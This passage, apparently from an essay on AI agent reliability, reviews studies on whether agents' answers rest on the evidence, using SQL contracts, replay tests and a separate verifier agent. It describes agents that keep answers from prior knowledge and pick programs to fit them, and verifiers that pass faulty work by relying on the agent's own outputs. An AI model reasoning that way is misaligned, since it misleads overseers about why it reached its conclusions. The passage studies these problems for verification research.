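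Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions, using three different prompts. The model wrote its queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and a checker compared each query with a correct one. The checker rejected the computation behind 11 of the 20 correct answers when the model wrote only a query, 13 of 22 when it first described the query in words, and 11 of 24 when it first wrote a contract.

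These figures probably overstate how often the computation was wrong, because the checker also rejects valid queries that it can't match to the correct one. The samples are also small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 11 of 20 is 31.5 to 76.9 per cent, and the results don't show that any prompt was better than the others. But this kind of error is important. An agent asked which region earned the most per customer, excluding trial accounts, might include them and still name the right region. Its answer would rest on the data, but the same query could give the wrong region next quarter.

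Descriptions in words were less reliable than the programs themselves. When the prompt asked for a description first, 83 of the 100 queries ran, but only 67 passed a check that the answer followed from the query and matched the description.

On the causal and counterfactual accounts, a program gives the company a nearly direct test of whether a conclusion rests on the evidence. Anyone can change one fact in the data, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. Zhang and Li's agents kept answering PECAM1 from prior knowledge after the swap. They couldn't have done so if the program had to supply the answer, because a program that ranked the genes by the chosen statistic would have returned PAX7.

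However, replaying the program tests only how its output depends on the data, not why the agent chose that program. Let $f_E$ be the program an agent writes after seeing the evidence $E$, and let $E'$ be an edited version of that evidence. A replay and a fresh run of the agent then give:

$$\text{replay: } f_E(E') \qquad\qquad \text{fresh run: } f_{E'}(E')$$

Suppose agent B sees that the first failure came 4 minutes after the update, so it writes a program that treats an update as the cause of any failure within the next 10 minutes. If the company edits the log so that the failure comes 40 minutes after the update, the replay prints "no". But if B had seen the edited log first, it might have set the limit at one hour, and its program would have printed "yes". Each program's output depends on the log, but B chooses the program that gives the answer it already had.

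Dutta and Moharir's "Isolation Principle" guards against this. By default, the agent should specify its computation before it sees any values in the data. It would then choose the same program for $E$ and $E'$, apart from chance variation between runs, and the replay would agree with the fresh run. They allow exceptions for tasks that require the agent to see the data first, such as looking for unusual values. In those cases, the contract should record what the agent saw and how this changed its plan. Their experiment didn't test the principle.

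Even an agent that hasn't seen the logs can build its prior knowledge into a program. B could write one that blames any failure on the latest update before it, however old that update is. The company would find this out by running the program on a few varied logs or just reading it. In a more complicated analysis, prior knowledge might affect dozens of small choices, such as which records to leave out, and each might look reasonable.

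A program also works best when the evidence consists of numbers or categories. If the cause of an outage appears only in an engineer's free-text note, the program may need a language model to interpret it. The company would then know that the answer depends on the model's reply, but not whether the reply depends on the note.

### Having a separate agent check the conclusion

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that examines an agent's finished work. One language model breaks the agent's account into separate claims. Another lists the requirements for a correct result, using the task and basic information about the starting files but not the agent's account or answer. Other models propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict, so no model can declare on its own that the work has passed.

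The program gives each intermediate claim in the agent's argument the weakest verdict among the claim and everything it relies on, but it judges the final result only against the requirements of the task. Sun and colleagues explain that a faulty step removes one line of support but doesn't show that the result is wrong.

Because of this exception, the system tests whether good reasons for the conclusion exist, not whether the agent reached it for those reasons. If the company's question required only the right cause, the verifier could open the logs, find that they support "yes", and pass agents A, B, C and D, even though D never opened the logs. In the terms from the case of the two jurors, the system tests for propositional justification but not for doxastic justification. None of the accounts of basing would let the company conclude from the verdict alone that the agent's answer rests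 on the logs.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded runs, five for each of 89 computing tasks. For each task, the verifier had to pick a successful run. It succeeded on 80 tasks, while a method that used the same model to score the written records succeeded on 74. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs, and of these the verifier got 30 right and the other method 24. One task was to write a fast program that calculates a property of a table of numbers. The benchmark gave one program full marks, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the program broke the task's stated rule.

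The verifier may not provide a meaningful check if it takes its evidence from the agent it is checking. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database. The verifier compared the agent's answer with the database the agent had repaired, and passed a faulty repair because the two agreed. In another run, it passed a wrong ranking of documents because it relied on the agent's own recorded calculation. A stronger model avoided the second error but not the first. This resembles semantic laundering, since the verifier treated the agent's own work as independent evidence.

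Checking is also expensive. An ordinary run took about 3 minutes, while verifying one took tens of minutes.

The system can also work alongside an agent, reporting failed checks before the agent finishes. With this help, an agent solved 73 of 87 computing tasks instead of 63, although its runs took about ten times as long. On one mathematical problem, the agent first gave the same wrong answer as an agent working alone, then corrected it after the verifier proved it wrong. Such a trace is more informative than one from an agent working alone because it includes a change of answer in response to new evidence. It still doesn't show what would have happened if the verifier had been wrong.

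A separate check is enough when the company only needs to know whether this answer is right and the verifier can examine the evidence itself. If the verifier finds the failures in the error log and rules out other causes, those findings give the company enough reason to believe that the update was to blame, regardless of Agent B's habit.

A verifier's confirmation isn't enough if the company plans to use the agent on outages that nobody will check. Suppose that updates caused 90 of the company's last 100 outages. Agent B would have been right 90 times, and a verifier would have confirmed each of those answers. On the next outage with a different cause, B would blame an update again. The company would also be wrong to count B's answer as additional evidence beyond the verifier's findings, because B would have given the same answer whatever the cause.
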